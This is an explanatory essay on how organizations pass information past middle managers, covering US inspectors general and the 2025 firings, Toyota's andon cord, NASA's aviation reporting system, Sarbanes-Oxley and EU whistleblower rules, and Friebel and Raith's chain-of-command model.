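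Inspectors do sometimes look at capacity, though. The housing department's inspector general examined how well several bodies could manage fraud risk, including the one running Puerto Rico's $20 billion disaster recovery programme, and found processes that were incomplete, reactive or absent. At the Department of Homeland Security, inspectors found that three agencies dealt with the end of certain immigrants' temporary permission to stay, but none was responsible for tracking when it ran out. Light's point seems to apply best to how the offices measure themselves. CIGIE acknowledges that many recommendations carry no dollar figure, so a finding that nobody is responsible for a task adds nothing to the $65.6 billion.

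### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* puts the number at 17, while Senators Grassley and Durbin, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, referred to 18 offices in a letter. The senators wrote that Congress had received neither the thirty days' notice nor the case-specific reasons, and asked for both immediately. By September, Trump had not replied.

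Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February 2025, led by Robert Storch, who had been inspector general at the Defense Department. On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had violated the Act ("That much is obvious") but refused to reinstate them. They had to show irreparable harm, and she did not think losing thirty days in office qualified, because the President could send Congress the proper notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

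Reyes postponed deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the two sides reported back to her in July 2026, after that decision. She then told them to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, and to arrange a conference for late August. When the Clearinghouse last updated its docket, on July 22, Reyes had found that the President broke the law but had not granted the eight plaintiffs a remedy.

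The government's case for presidential control begins with Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President. Katz (2025) reports in *Judge* that the dismissal notes relied on Article II. On this view, an official who issues subpoenas and investigates crimes for the government is using the President's power, so Congress may not make the President wait or explain himself before removing that official. The democratic argument is that voters can replace a President whose judgment they distrust, but not an inspector general. A leader also needs to trust the people who look on his behalf. Montgomery chose his liaison officers personally, and it would be odd to make him keep his predecessor's.

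The Supreme Court has moved some way towards this position. In *Slaughter* it struck down the removal protections of Federal Trade Commission members, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes further cases over whether the President may dismiss lower officials at will. But the commissioners' protection limited the grounds for removal, while the Inspector General Act requires only notice and an explanation, so a court could accept *Slaughter* in full and still uphold the thirty-day rule. Reyes left this open, writing "Even assuming that the IGA comports with Article II". One federal judge rejected the broad argument in the case of a dismissed Manhattan prosecutor, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

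Critics answer that Montgomery's officers watched his subordinates, while an inspector general also watches the leader's own choices on behalf of Congress. If the President can dismiss an inspector without notice, Congress may hear about a problem only when the President does not mind. The thirty days' notice matters more to Congress than to the inspector because it gives Congress time to ask whether the inspector was about to publish something.

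Lawfare (2025) argued within days of the dismissals that the independence of inspectors general depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended them, and doubted that it would. Events so far support that view. Two senior senators asked for the reasons for the dismissals, and a judge agreed that the law required reasons, but the removals stood. By September 2025 Trump had nominated replacements at five of the eight agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one of them.

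The effect of the removals on the flow of information is harder to determine. The offices kept most of their staff and went on working. Successful criminal prosecutions rose from 3,675 in fiscal year 2024 to 3,957 in fiscal year 2025, and successful civil actions rose from 1,015 to 1,332. The value of audit recommendations fell from about $53 billion to $45 billion, well within its usual yearly variation. But cases often take years, so many of the 2025 results must come from work that began before January 2025. If the new inspectors avoid awkward subjects, the annual totals won't show it, because they don't include reports that were never started.

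### The Pentagon's complaint process

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how inspectors general in his department handle complaints without changing the law. In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, he said that complainers and poor performers were using the process as a weapon, and he promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints. An accompanying memorandum required inspectors to judge within about a week whether a complaint was credible, to keep both the complainant and the accused informed of progress, and to identify people who complained repeatedly without good evidence.

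Hegseth had a fair point about delay. A long investigation can hold up an officer's promotion even if it clears him, and a malicious colleague can exploit that. Regular updates would also help honest complainants. But a week is very little time to judge a complaint. A sergeant who suspects that a contractor is billing for work it never did usually cannot see the invoices. Inspectors can see them, and that access is a large part of the reason for having inspectors. If they reject complaints that arrive without documents, they will screen out many false complaints but also some of the most useful ones.

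Hegseth also had a personal interest in the office. Its staff were then investigating his use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss planned air strikes in Yemen. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested the investigation. The office's report, published in December 2025, found that he had broken department rules and could have put American pilots at risk. The office had lost its confirmed inspector general that January but could still publish findings against the head of its own department, which is good evidence against the worst fears about the removals. However, the messages were already public, and two powerful senators had asked for the inquiry. An unknown sergeant has neither advantage, and if he expects to be put on a list of repeat complainants, he may not report the contractor a second time.

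## The view that workers should raise the alarm: andon cords and anonymous reporting lines

A sergeant who sees a contractor bill for work it never did knows something a visiting general or inspector would not know to ask about. This is the main argument for channels that workers initiate. An auditor who checks a small sample will probably miss six false invoices among 4,000, but the clerk who typed them may know about all six.

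Workers also know things that an observer standing beside them would miss. For *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, Adler (1992) interviewed people at NUMMI, a California car factory that Toyota ran as a joint venture with General Motors. Ted Holman, a team leader in the body shop, told him that anyone can watch a job and suggest improvements that sound good, but only the person doing it can see all the small things that matter, such as the height of the stock or the position of the hoses. Joel Smith, a union representative, said that when most American car plants set work standards, an engineer designed a task in his office, the foreman changed it to suit himself, and the worker ignored both of them. The worker might pretend to follow the foreman's version when the boss walked by, so a leader touring such a plant could see a method that workers didn't normally use.

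### How the andon cord works

Toyota traces the principle of the andon cord to its founding family's looms. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes a 1924 automatic loom that stopped when it detected certain faults, instead of weaving bad cloth until somebody noticed. On a car assembly line, people have to notice many of the faults.

Toyota explained the procedure in a 1992 booklet, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls a rope overhead or presses a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard, the andon, and the supervisor hurries to the station with that number. (Toyota has begun replacing the ropes with wireless buttons, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory “Andon Cord” for Wireless Buttons*.)

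After the pull, the line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which each worker completes one job. A second post on Lean Blog (2026), citing Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, puts the time between the pull and the stop at roughly 5 to 30 seconds. If the team leader arrives and helps solve the problem within that time, a second pull cancels the stop. For example, if a car spends 55 seconds at each station and a worker finds a fault after 35 of them, the team leader has 20 seconds to get there and deal with it.

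The delay gives the team leader a chance to help and protects everyone else's work. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* explains that a line that could halt at any point would interrupt all the other workers mid-task, and some might then assemble a part incorrectly. When the line reaches the fixed position, all the workers have just finished their tasks.

Repairing a car does not remove the cause of the fault. At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker named Dwayne Crowder once found a patch covering the holes where he had to plug in some wiring clips. He pulled the cord, and a quick repair spared the customer a rattle. But if somebody earlier on the line was putting the patches in the wrong place, the next car would have the same fault. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes a second stage, in which the company analyses how often problems occur and what kind they are. Five calls from the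 same station in a morning would be a good reason to check the work done at the stations before it.

The andon cord signals the nearest leader first, so it bypasses middle managers less completely than a letter to the chief executive would. However, a team leader can soften a written report before passing it on, whereas everyone in sight of the board, including a plant manager on the floor, sees the lamp when the team leader does.

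The team leader and those above him still control what happens next, and they can fail to learn from the signal. Bob Silva, a team leader at NUMMI who belonged to a dissenting group in the union, complained to Adler that group leaders had begun to run over and immediately pull the cord again to keep the line going, sometimes without finding out why the worker had pulled it. Silva guessed that people upstairs were tracking who caused the lost time and pressuring the group leaders. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem was temporary. If Silva was right, upper managers were learning during that period how many minutes each group lost, but very little about what was wrong with the cars.

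### Why very few pulls can be a bad sign

Tierney, in *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, reported in 2004 that workers at Georgetown pulled their cords 2,500 times a shift. Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota's methods, cites the plant's virtual tour for a matching figure of 5,000 a day, or about two and a half pulls per vehicle. The stoppages came to only six to eight minutes a shift. If the average stop lasted half a minute, about one pull in 180 stopped the line. IndustryWeek's *Toyota Alters Face Of Production* reports that the lines at Georgetown stopped hundreds of times a shift. That is hard to reconcile with six to eight minutes of stoppages unless most stops lasted only a second or two, or the magazine was counting pulls.

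Tierney compared Georgetown with a General Motors plant in Oshawa, near Toronto, where andon cords had hung along the line for a year and a half. A supervisor there said the plant used to get 17 pulls a day and was now aiming for six. Georgetown's workers pulled the cord nearly 300 times as often as Oshawa's used to. The difference is very large even if the supervisor meant only part of the plant.

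The number of pulls depends on how many problems there are and how often workers report the ones they see. Suppose one plant has seven problems a day and its workers report nearly all of them, while another has 600 and its workers report one in a hundred. Both record about six pulls. A manager who sees only that number cannot tell the two plants apart, and if she sets a target of six, she gives her supervisors a reason to discourage any more. Tierney noted that Oshawa's target might lead workers to look less hard for faults. Taiichi Ohno, who led the development of the gemba walk, reportedly said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

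To tell the two apart, the manager needs a measure that does not depend on workers' willingness to pull the cord, such as the number of faults inspectors find at the end of the line. At Georgetown, 95 percent of the cars came off the line needing no further work, so the frequent pulls were not a sign of trouble. But Oshawa had just won J.D. Power's North American quality award for 2003. A plant with few pulls can evidently build good cars too, perhaps because it catches faults in other ways.

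A falling number of pulls can also be a sign of progress. Gary Convis, then NUMMI's head of manufacturing, told Adler that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and the line stopped for about 30 minutes a shift. He measured improvement by how both figures gradually fell. By 2004 Convis was running Georgetown, where he told Tierney that at Toyota it was a problem if the line ran 100 percent of the time, because life is not that perfect. The two statements are compatible if pulls fall because somebody has removed the causes. NUMMI's workers pulled the cord about a fiftieth as often as Georgetown's, but their line was stopped for about four times as long. They may have been saving the cord for problems too big to solve in a few seconds, though the comparison is rough because Convis was describing only one line.

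Workers also have a personal reason not to pull the cord. The Lean Blog post on the 1992 booklet points out that pulling it has immediate drawbacks for the worker, who lights up his own station's number, brings a supervisor over and may hold up his colleagues. If he says nothing, the defect turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't attributed to anyone. His choice then depends largely on how the supervisor reacted last time, and especially on how she reacted when he was wrong. *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (Lean Blog, 2012) describes a visit to Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan, where workers pulled the cords almost constantly and team leaders fixed the problem or confirmed that there was none. False alarms seem to have been routine there.

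The andon cord suits problems that threaten nobody's job, such as a misplaced patch. It would be a poor way to report that the team leader is falsifying inspection records, because pulling the cord lights a lamp that calls the team leader over. A worker reporting that needs a channel that goes to someone else and does not reveal the worker's identity to everyone in the building.

### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

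On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the controller had interpreted the approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no regular channel for passing the warning to TWA's.

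The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA employs aviation experts but has no power to penalize pilots. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is open to pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees a hazard.

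The paper form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name, address and telephone number. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and may call the reporter with questions. Once they have no more questions, NASA makes the confidential report anonymous. It date-stamps the strip and sends it back without keeping a copy, removes other names, and deletes or blurs details that could identify the reporter, such as the date and the airline. NASA puts what remains in a public database and, if the hazard is urgent, alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

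The reporter gets two kinds of protection from penalties. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, for example from a radar recording that shows an aircraft at the wrong altitude, its advisory circular on the programme says that it may record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence, provided that he can prove with the returned strip that he sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and his first in five years, and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that he is unfit to fly.

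NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so the programme is unsuitable for a mechanic who wants to reveal that his employer forges maintenance records. It also leaves some information out of other reports to protect the reporters, which makes it much better for finding dangerous procedures than bad managers. The FAA can learn that pilots keep misreading the chart for a certain airport, but not that the chief pilot of a particular airline is pressing tired crews to fly.

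### Section 301: complaints to the board's audit committee

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, sent its chairman, Kenneth Lay, an unsigned letter warning of accounting scandals, and then met him to explain her concerns. Lay gave the matter to the company's regular outside law firm, which had worked on some of the transactions she was worried about. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

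Watkins took her complaint to the top of the company, which was the wrong place to send it. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, instead requires the audit committee of every company listed on a US stock exchange to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The committee's members are directors who may not accept any fee from the company except for their work on the board. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor and can engage its own lawyers at the company's expense. A finance clerk can thus send a complaint about the chief financial officer to people who work for neither that officer nor the chief executive.

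But Section 301 leaves nearly everything else to the company. It sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint and doesn't require the company to tell the employee the outcome. When the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rule in 2003, it chose not to prescribe a procedure. A company can have an outside firm answer the calls and let its own lawyers sort them and give the committee a quarterly summary. If those lawyers report to the chief executive, he may influence what the directors hear.

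The committee must also provide for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of concerns by employees. The section does not define either word. In practice, a company has to accept complaints from people who give no name and should keep secret the names of those who do.

Another part of the Act, section 806, protects employees from retaliation. An employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be securities fraud, to a supervisor or to the government, may complain to the Labor Department if her employer dismisses or demotes her for it. She has 180 days to do so, and can win back her job and lost pay. She must show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she does not also have to prove that the employer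 meant to retaliate.

### The European directive: deadlines for an answer

The European Union's 2019 directive on protecting people who report breaches of Union law requires organizations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, with some exceptions for small public bodies. It covers areas such as product safety, transport, public procurement, financial services and the environment. Current and former employees, job applicants and contractors can claim its protection.

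The organization must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. Suppose an engineer reports on March 1 that her company has been shipping heaters that failed a safety test. The company has until March 8 to acknowledge her report. If it does so on March 8, it has until June 8 to tell her what it is doing about the heaters.

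The engineer can also go to a public authority, straight away or after trying the company. The authority has the same deadlines of seven days and three months, though it can take six months if it can justify the delay. If it doesn't take appropriate action in that time, she may go to the press and keep her legal protection. She may do so at once if she has reasonable grounds to think that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is colluding with the company. The deadlines keep her informed and also give the company a reason to answer, because someone else may take up the matter if it ignores her for a fixed time.

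The directive's weak point is the internal recipient, which must be an impartial person or department but does not have to be the board. At a company with 60 workers, the recipient may well be the head of personnel, who works for the chief executive and is friendly with the manager the report is about. Section 301 provides a more independent recipient for complaints about the accounts, but the directive covers a much wider range of subjects and gives the reporter a better chance of an answer.

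It also protects the employee somewhat better against retaliation. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, such as a dismissal or a lost promotion, the court must presume that the report caused the harm. The employer then has to prove that it acted for a different and proper reason. She qualifies if she had reasonable grounds at the time to believe her report was true, even if it turns out to be wrong.

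### Anonymous or confidential

An employee who reports confidentially relies on the law, as well as the recipient's honesty, to keep her name secret. The directive allows the authorities to disclose a reporter's name when a national investigation or a court case requires it, including to protect the rights of the accused. They normally have to warn her first, but she cannot stop the disclosure.

An anonymous report avoids that risk but makes follow-up questions difficult. A note that reads "look at the invoices from the Lyon office" may leave an audit committee with 4,000 documents to check. Asking which supplier the sender meant might cut that to 40. Some companies partly solve this with a website that gives senders a case number and a password, so they can return and answer questions anonymously. The company still gets no answers if the sender is too frightened to return.

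Anonymity can also weaken her legal protection. To win a retaliation case, an employee generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected she made the report. If she hid her identity well, this may be hard to prove when her manager guesses correctly and dismisses her for "poor performance". The directive protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, but it lets each member state decide whether organizations have to accept anonymous reports.

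The details of an anonymous complaint can still reveal who made it, just as details from a skip-level meeting can reveal who spoke. NASA can make such details less specific, but an audit committee usually needs them to investigate.

NASA avoids much of this conflict by questioning the reporter first and then destroying the record of their name. This works because NASA wants to learn about a hazard and does not need a witness afterwards. An investigator who hopes to dismiss or prosecute someone may need the reporter again months later, to explain a document or to testify. For accusations of wrongdoing, a confidential report to someone outside the accused manager's control therefore seems better if the employee trusts that person. A company that also accepts anonymous reports will hear from some of the employees who do not trust that person.

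### Malicious reports

The usual objection to anonymous reporting is that it lets people make false accusations at no risk to themselves. Hegseth had this in mind when he promised to end anonymous complaints at the Pentagon.

A pilot who uses NASA's form to denounce a colleague gains nothing, because the analysts remove the colleague's name. Pilots who report on themselves may be tempted to make a reckless decision sound like an honest mistake to avoid a penalty. The FAA limits this by judging for itself, from the other evidence, whether the violation was inadvertent.

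Section 301 sets no penalty for false complaints and gives the person accused no rights. Its main safeguard is that the committee can usually check accounting complaints against the books, and can pay outside accountants to do it. Section 806 protects only employees who reasonably believe what they report, so an employee who lies under her own name can lose her job, but neither section does much to deter anonymous lies.

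The European directive gives the accused the most protection. The recipient of a report must keep the accused person's identity confidential during the inquiry, and the accused has the right to be heard and to see their file. Member states must provide penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and compensation for those they harm. But a penalty cannot deter someone nobody can identify, so the useful safeguards against malicious anonymous reports are the rules on how the recipient handles them.

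The most important of these is to treat an anonymous report as a reason to check something, not as evidence on its own. If a false accusation names an invoice, an accountant can often disprove it in an afternoon without the accused hearing about it. A claim that the finance director "is corrupt" is much harder to disprove and can do more damage. The recipient can ask the sender for specifics, and close the case if no answer comes and nothing else supports the claim. This will sometimes mean dropping a true report because the sender was too scared to write again.

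A reporter's spite also doesn't show that her report is false. A clerk who hates her manager may be the only person who has checked his expenses, and if the receipts are forged, her reason for checking doesn't matter. The preamble to the directive likewise treats a reporter's motives as irrelevant to whether she deserves protection.

Honest people also make mistaken reports, and the andon cord handles these much better than an anonymous reporting line does. A false alarm on the assembly line takes up perhaps twenty seconds of a team leader's time, so Toyota can encourage workers to pull the cord on a hunch. A mistaken accusation of fraud can leave an innocent manager under suspicion for months. An organization that wants employees to report problems before they are sure will find this much easier if they can report a faulty part or a confusing procedure without accusing anyone.

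## The view that information should keep to the chain of command

When a message bypasses a middle manager and reaches the leader, it usually reflects badly on the manager, even if it concerns only a faulty part, because the leader will wonder why the manager did not pass it on. A manager who expects such messages may start to treat the people who could send them differently. Defenders of the chain of command think that this harm, together with the burden of handling raw reports, can outweigh what the leader learns.

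### Fayol's chain and his gangplank

Henri Fayol, a French engineer who ran a mining company, gave the classic statement of the rule that information should follow the chain of command in *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916). He called the line of superiors from the highest authority to the lowest rank the "scalar chain". He was less strict about it than his reputation suggests. Reshef writes in *General and Industrial Management*, a set of lecture notes on Fayol's book, that Fayol thought it an error to leave the chain needlessly but a greater one to keep to it when the business would suffer. Fayol held that an employee who has to choose, and cannot ask his superior, should have the courage to do what the general interest requires. He added that employees will only do this if their superiors have set the example.

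Fayol also allowed a regular shortcut. He pictured the hierarchy as a double ladder with the head of the firm at the top. If a foreman at the mine, five levels down one side, has to tell a foreman at the ironworks, five levels down the other, that tomorrow's coal will be late, a strict chain of command sends his message up five levels and down five. It passes through nine other people and may lose something at each handover. Fayol would let the two foremen talk directly, across what he called a gangplank, provided that their immediate superiors have authorized the contact and that the foremen promptly tell them what they have agreed. If the foremen cannot agree, the matter goes back to the chain of command.

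A gangplank joins two people on different branches and carries nothing to the top, so it is not a skip-level channel. But it shows that Fayol wanted to keep superiors informed. They don't have to carry the message themselves, as long as they know what their people are arranging. A leader could apply the same condition to skip-level meetings, as Falcone's vice president roughly does when she tells the director about them beforehand. The condition doesn't help an employee who wants to report her own manager, since she would have to tell him first. She would have to rely on Fayol's exception for harm to the business and judge for herself whether it applies.

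### Sparing the top from overload

A leader who opens a channel to everyone may get far more messages than she can read. In a company with four levels below the leader, where she and every manager have ten direct subordinates, 10,000 people work at the bottom level. If 1 percent of them write to her in a week, and each message takes her twenty minutes to read and look into, she needs about 33 hours for them. Their own managers could have settled most of these matters in a few minutes, and would have vetted the rest.

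Abel, a US Coast Guard lieutenant who wrote for the US Naval Institute soon after the American invasion of Panama in 1989, notes that the British flagship *Hermes* handled an average of 800 printed messages a day during the Falklands conflict of 1982. That is one every 108 seconds in a fairly small war. Abel warns that leaders who try to decide everything under such a load will consider a few decisions fully and neglect others that are just as urgent.

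A subordinate can also overload a leader on purpose. When American forces invaded Grenada in 1983, their commander, Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf, flooded his superiors with situation reports. He later explained that he wanted them to spend their energy reading his messages, "not telling me what to do". A leader may learn less by asking for everything than by asking for a summary if her subordinate wants to keep her busy.

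Somebody does have to sort the messages, but it need not be the manager they concern. An intake office can sort them, as the American inspectors general do with their hundreds of thousands of hotline complaints. If overload were the main reason for the rule, leaders would probably complain most when an employee breaks it. In practice the complaint often comes from the bypassed manager, and two economists took this as a sign that the rule has another purpose.

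### A weak manager's reason to hire weak subordinates

In *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (2000), Friebel and Raith explained the chain of command by its effect on hiring rather than by the leader's workload. They published a later version as *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004). In firms that fill senior jobs by promoting people from below, an able subordinate may get her boss's job by convincing the leader that she would do it better. A weak manager may therefore prefer to hire someone who will never outshine him. If subordinates can reach the leader only through him, a strong one threatens him much less, and he has more reason to hire one.

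In the model, the problem remains even though the leader watches results and a manager who hires weak people will run a weak unit.

The model has a leader, a middle manager, a subordinate and two periods of work. The leader appoints the manager without knowing whether he is good or bad at the job. The manager finds out once he starts, and then hires the subordinate. His recruiting effort, a number between 0 and 1, is the chance that the subordinate is good. The two carry out a project that either succeeds or fails. Its chance of success is q_gg if both are good, q_gb if only the manager is good, q_bg if only the subordinate is good, and q_bb if both are bad.

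A good subordinate with a bad manager can prove that she is better than he is. Her proof might be a memo she wrote recommending an investment that he rejected and that would have earned more than the one he chose. The openness of the channel, φ, is the chance that her proof reaches the leader. At φ = 0 the firm strictly enforces the chain of command, and at φ = 1 the proof always gets through.

If the leader receives the proof, she dismisses the manager and promotes the subordinate. If she hears nothing, she keeps the manager after a success and replaces him with an outsider after a failure.

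The manager therefore cares about his chance of keeping his job into the second period. A bad manager with a bad subordinate keeps it if the project succeeds, which has probability q_bb. With a good subordinate, the project is more likely to succeed, but the manager keeps his job only if it succeeds and the proof fails to get through, which has probability (1 − φ)q_bg. He earns r_M while he keeps his job and r_B if he loses it, and he multiplies second-period pay by δ, the weight he gives the future relative to the present.

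Hiring has two costs for him. Searching for a good subordinate costs k₀ times the square of his effort. Persuading the leader to approve a poor candidate costs k₁ times the square of (1 − effort), so a high k₁ means that the leader controls his hiring closely. If he weighs these costs against his chance of keeping his job, a bad manager chooses

effort = [2k₁ + δ((1 − φ)q_bg − q_bb)(r_M − r_B)] / [2(k₀ + k₁)]

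with a minimum of zero. Effort falls as φ rises. When φ is greater than 1 − q_bb/q_bg, a good subordinate lowers his chance of survival, and he tries to avoid hiring one. A good manager's effort does not depend on φ, because no subordinate can prove that she is better than he is.

### An example in numbers

Friebel and Raith give no worked example, so the numbers and arithmetic here are illustrative. Let q_gg = 1, q_gb = 0.7, q_bg = 0.6, q_bb = 0.3 and k₀ = 0.5. Suppose the leader has no control over hiring (k₁ = 0), both periods count equally (δ = 1), and the pay gap r_M − r_B is 1. A bad manager's effort is then 0.3 − 0.6φ.

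The channel exposes him only if he has hired a good subordinate and her proof gets through. The chance of that is φ × (0.3 − 0.6φ), which is largest at φ = 0.25. Working out how openness affects the unit's work also requires assuming that 70 percent of the managers the leader appoints are good, as are 70 percent of the subordinates managers hire for the second period.

| Openness φ | Chance that a bad manager hires a good subordinate | Chance that the channel exposes him | Expected successes over both periods |
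|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 2.4% | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 3.75% | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 2.4% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | 1.01 |

When φ is 0.5 or higher, the channel exposes no bad managers, because each has made sure that he has no subordinate who could expose him. A leader who hears no complaints through a wide-open channel may conclude that her managers are good.

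The firm does best with the channel closed, even though a closed channel never exposes bad managers. At φ = 0.25, occasionally promoting a good subordinate adds about 0.007 expected successes, but worse hiring removes about 0.046. A good subordinate is useful to the firm even if the leader never learns that she is better than her boss. The channel affects hiring under every bad manager but exposes fewer than one in twenty-five of them.

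### When an open channel pays

Full openness can still be best for a firm in this model, but Friebel and Raith prove that at least one of three conditions must hold: the leader has some control over the manager's hiring, future output counts for more than present output, or openness has benefits other than exposing bad managers.

Control over hiring makes a large difference. If k₁ rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example, a bad manager's effort becomes 0.65 − 0.3φ. Even with a fully open channel, 35 percent of bad managers then have a good subordinate, and the channel exposes all of them. Openness of about 0.3 gives the best results, and fully opening the channel lowers output by only about 2 percent compared with closing it.

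Friebel and Raith explain the condition about the future in a 2001 draft of the published article. A firm may care so much about later output that it wants a bad manager to hire a bad subordinate, because their project will then probably fail and the leader can get rid of the manager sooner. This seems a poor reason for a real firm to hold skip-level meetings.

The other benefits of openness probably matter most in practice. The model covers only one kind of message, in which a subordinate shows that she is better than her boss. A pilot who reports a misleading chart to NASA does not threaten anybody's job, and neither does a worker who pulls an andon cord over a misplaced patch. A leader can limit the damage by restricting what a channel accepts. A clerk cannot use an audit committee's channel for accounting complaints to argue that she should be finance director, but she could use an open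 invitation to talk about "anything on your mind".

A firm can also keep the channel open and promise the manager severance pay if he loses his job after his project succeeds, which in the model happens only when a good subordinate has exposed him. If the payment equals the discounted pay gap, he no longer minds exposure, and he works as hard as he would under a strict chain of command. But in the example the payment would cost 1, while replacing an exposed manager after a success raises the chance of another success only from 0.6 to 0.91, so the leader would rather keep the bad manager than pay him to leave. For severance to work, the pay gap must be small enough and both sides must be able to verify whether the project succeeded.

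A firm that takes hiring away from managers altogether loses the judgment of the person who usually knows best what the job needs. A frightened manager could also still protect himself by taking credit for his subordinate's ideas, withholding information she needs or giving her poor evaluations. Friebel and Raith point out that the same formula applies if "effort" means training a subordinate rather than finding one, so even a firm with an excellent personnel department may have managers who teach their people as little as they can.

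Some organizations remove the rivalry itself. Universities give professors tenure, which the economist Lorne Carmichael has explained as a way to let them hire junior colleagues better than themselves. Other employers promote by seniority or never promote anyone into an immediate superior's job. Each policy has a drawback that the chain of command avoids. For example, a firm that guarantees its managers' jobs cannot dismiss one whose unit keeps failing.

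### What the model assumes

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a bad subordinate can't expose a bad manager. In the model, she has no proof that she would do better, so hiring her protects him. Friebel and Raith acknowledge that without this assumption he could not protect himself in this way. The assumption is reasonable for questions of ability, where the leader needs something to compare the manager with. It is much less reasonable for misconduct, because even a mediocre clerk can photograph a forged receipt. A manager who steals therefore gains less by hiring mediocre clerks.

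The subordinate in the model also cannot forge evidence, which rules out malicious reports and makes an open channel look safer than it is. On the other hand, the manager cannot choose how hard to work on the project or whether to break rules, so the model leaves out the possibility that he behaves better because somebody might report him.

Friebel and Raith's theory predicts that skip-level communication will be more restricted where managers control hiring, where a manager would lose a lot of pay by leaving, and where firms mostly promote from within. They do not test these predictions, though others could. Their support comes from management books, such as one from 1972 in which T. M. Lillico wrote that open-door policies often make the bypassed managers suspicious. They also cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 percent said that subordinates appraised their bosses. The survey result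 fits the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that managers dislike being graded and have enough influence to prevent it.

One of Friebel and Raith's cases counts against a strict rule as much as for it. David Edwards, a manager at Citicorp, found that the bank was engaging in illegal practices and told his boss, who advised him to forget about it. Edwards went over his boss's head, and eventually to the board. The directors acted against the practices but fired Edwards for being disruptive. Friebel and Raith use the story to show how firms discourage people from going around their bosses. A senior manager may help discourage them because he fears that a subordinate who is rewarded for reporting one boss will report him next. But a firm that punishes everyone who breaks the chain will deter employees who want to report wrongdoing as well as those who want their boss's job.

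### What bypassed managers and their employees report

In *Being Bypassed*, Blacher (2025) asked 25 first-level engineering managers at American technology organizations about skip-level meetings, in which their own bosses meet with their staff. He found surprisingly broad support for the meetings, which many of the managers' organizations held. If the model described most workplaces well, managers should dislike them. The managers' views varied with their culture, their generation and the format of the meetings. *Skip-Level Meetings* (2025), the dissertation on which the paper draws, also names psychological safety, meaning how safe people feel to speak openly, and organizational dynamics as influences on their views.

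This is some evidence against the idea that managers generally resent such meetings, but hardly any against the idea that weak ones do. A manager who turns down strong applicants to protect himself is unlikely to tell a researcher about it, and may not admit it to himself. Blacher studied what managers thought and felt, but testing the model would require looking at whom they hired. His sample also comes from an industry where the model predicts little resistance. He describes American technology firms as having high turnover, and an engineering manager who can find a similar job elsewhere at similar pay loses little if a subordinate replaces him. Managers who have waited twenty years for their positions might resist the same meetings more. Little other research could resolve the question. Schilpzand, Nerona and colleagues, in *Leadership in Layers*, a review of studies on leaders two levels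 up, call the work so far dispersed.

Employees who go over a boss's head usually cite his failings rather than a wish to take his job. Jeffrey Kassing surveyed about 150 employees in health care, banking, information technology and other industries in a large American city. According to strategy+business' *Why Employees Break the Chain of Command*, which summarizes his 2009 article, the most common reason was that the boss had failed to act on a problem the employee raised, either shrugging it off or making a promise he did not keep. Others went around a boss who did his job badly, for example by mismanaging holidays, workflow or performance reviews. A third group reported harassment, unethical conduct or abuse of the organization's rules.

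Most of these people seem to have had a better reason than ambition, and those whose bosses ignored them had tried the chain of command first. Fayol's exception easily covers them. A firm could therefore prevent many bypasses by getting managers to answer when someone raises a problem, which would cost less than setting up a new channel.

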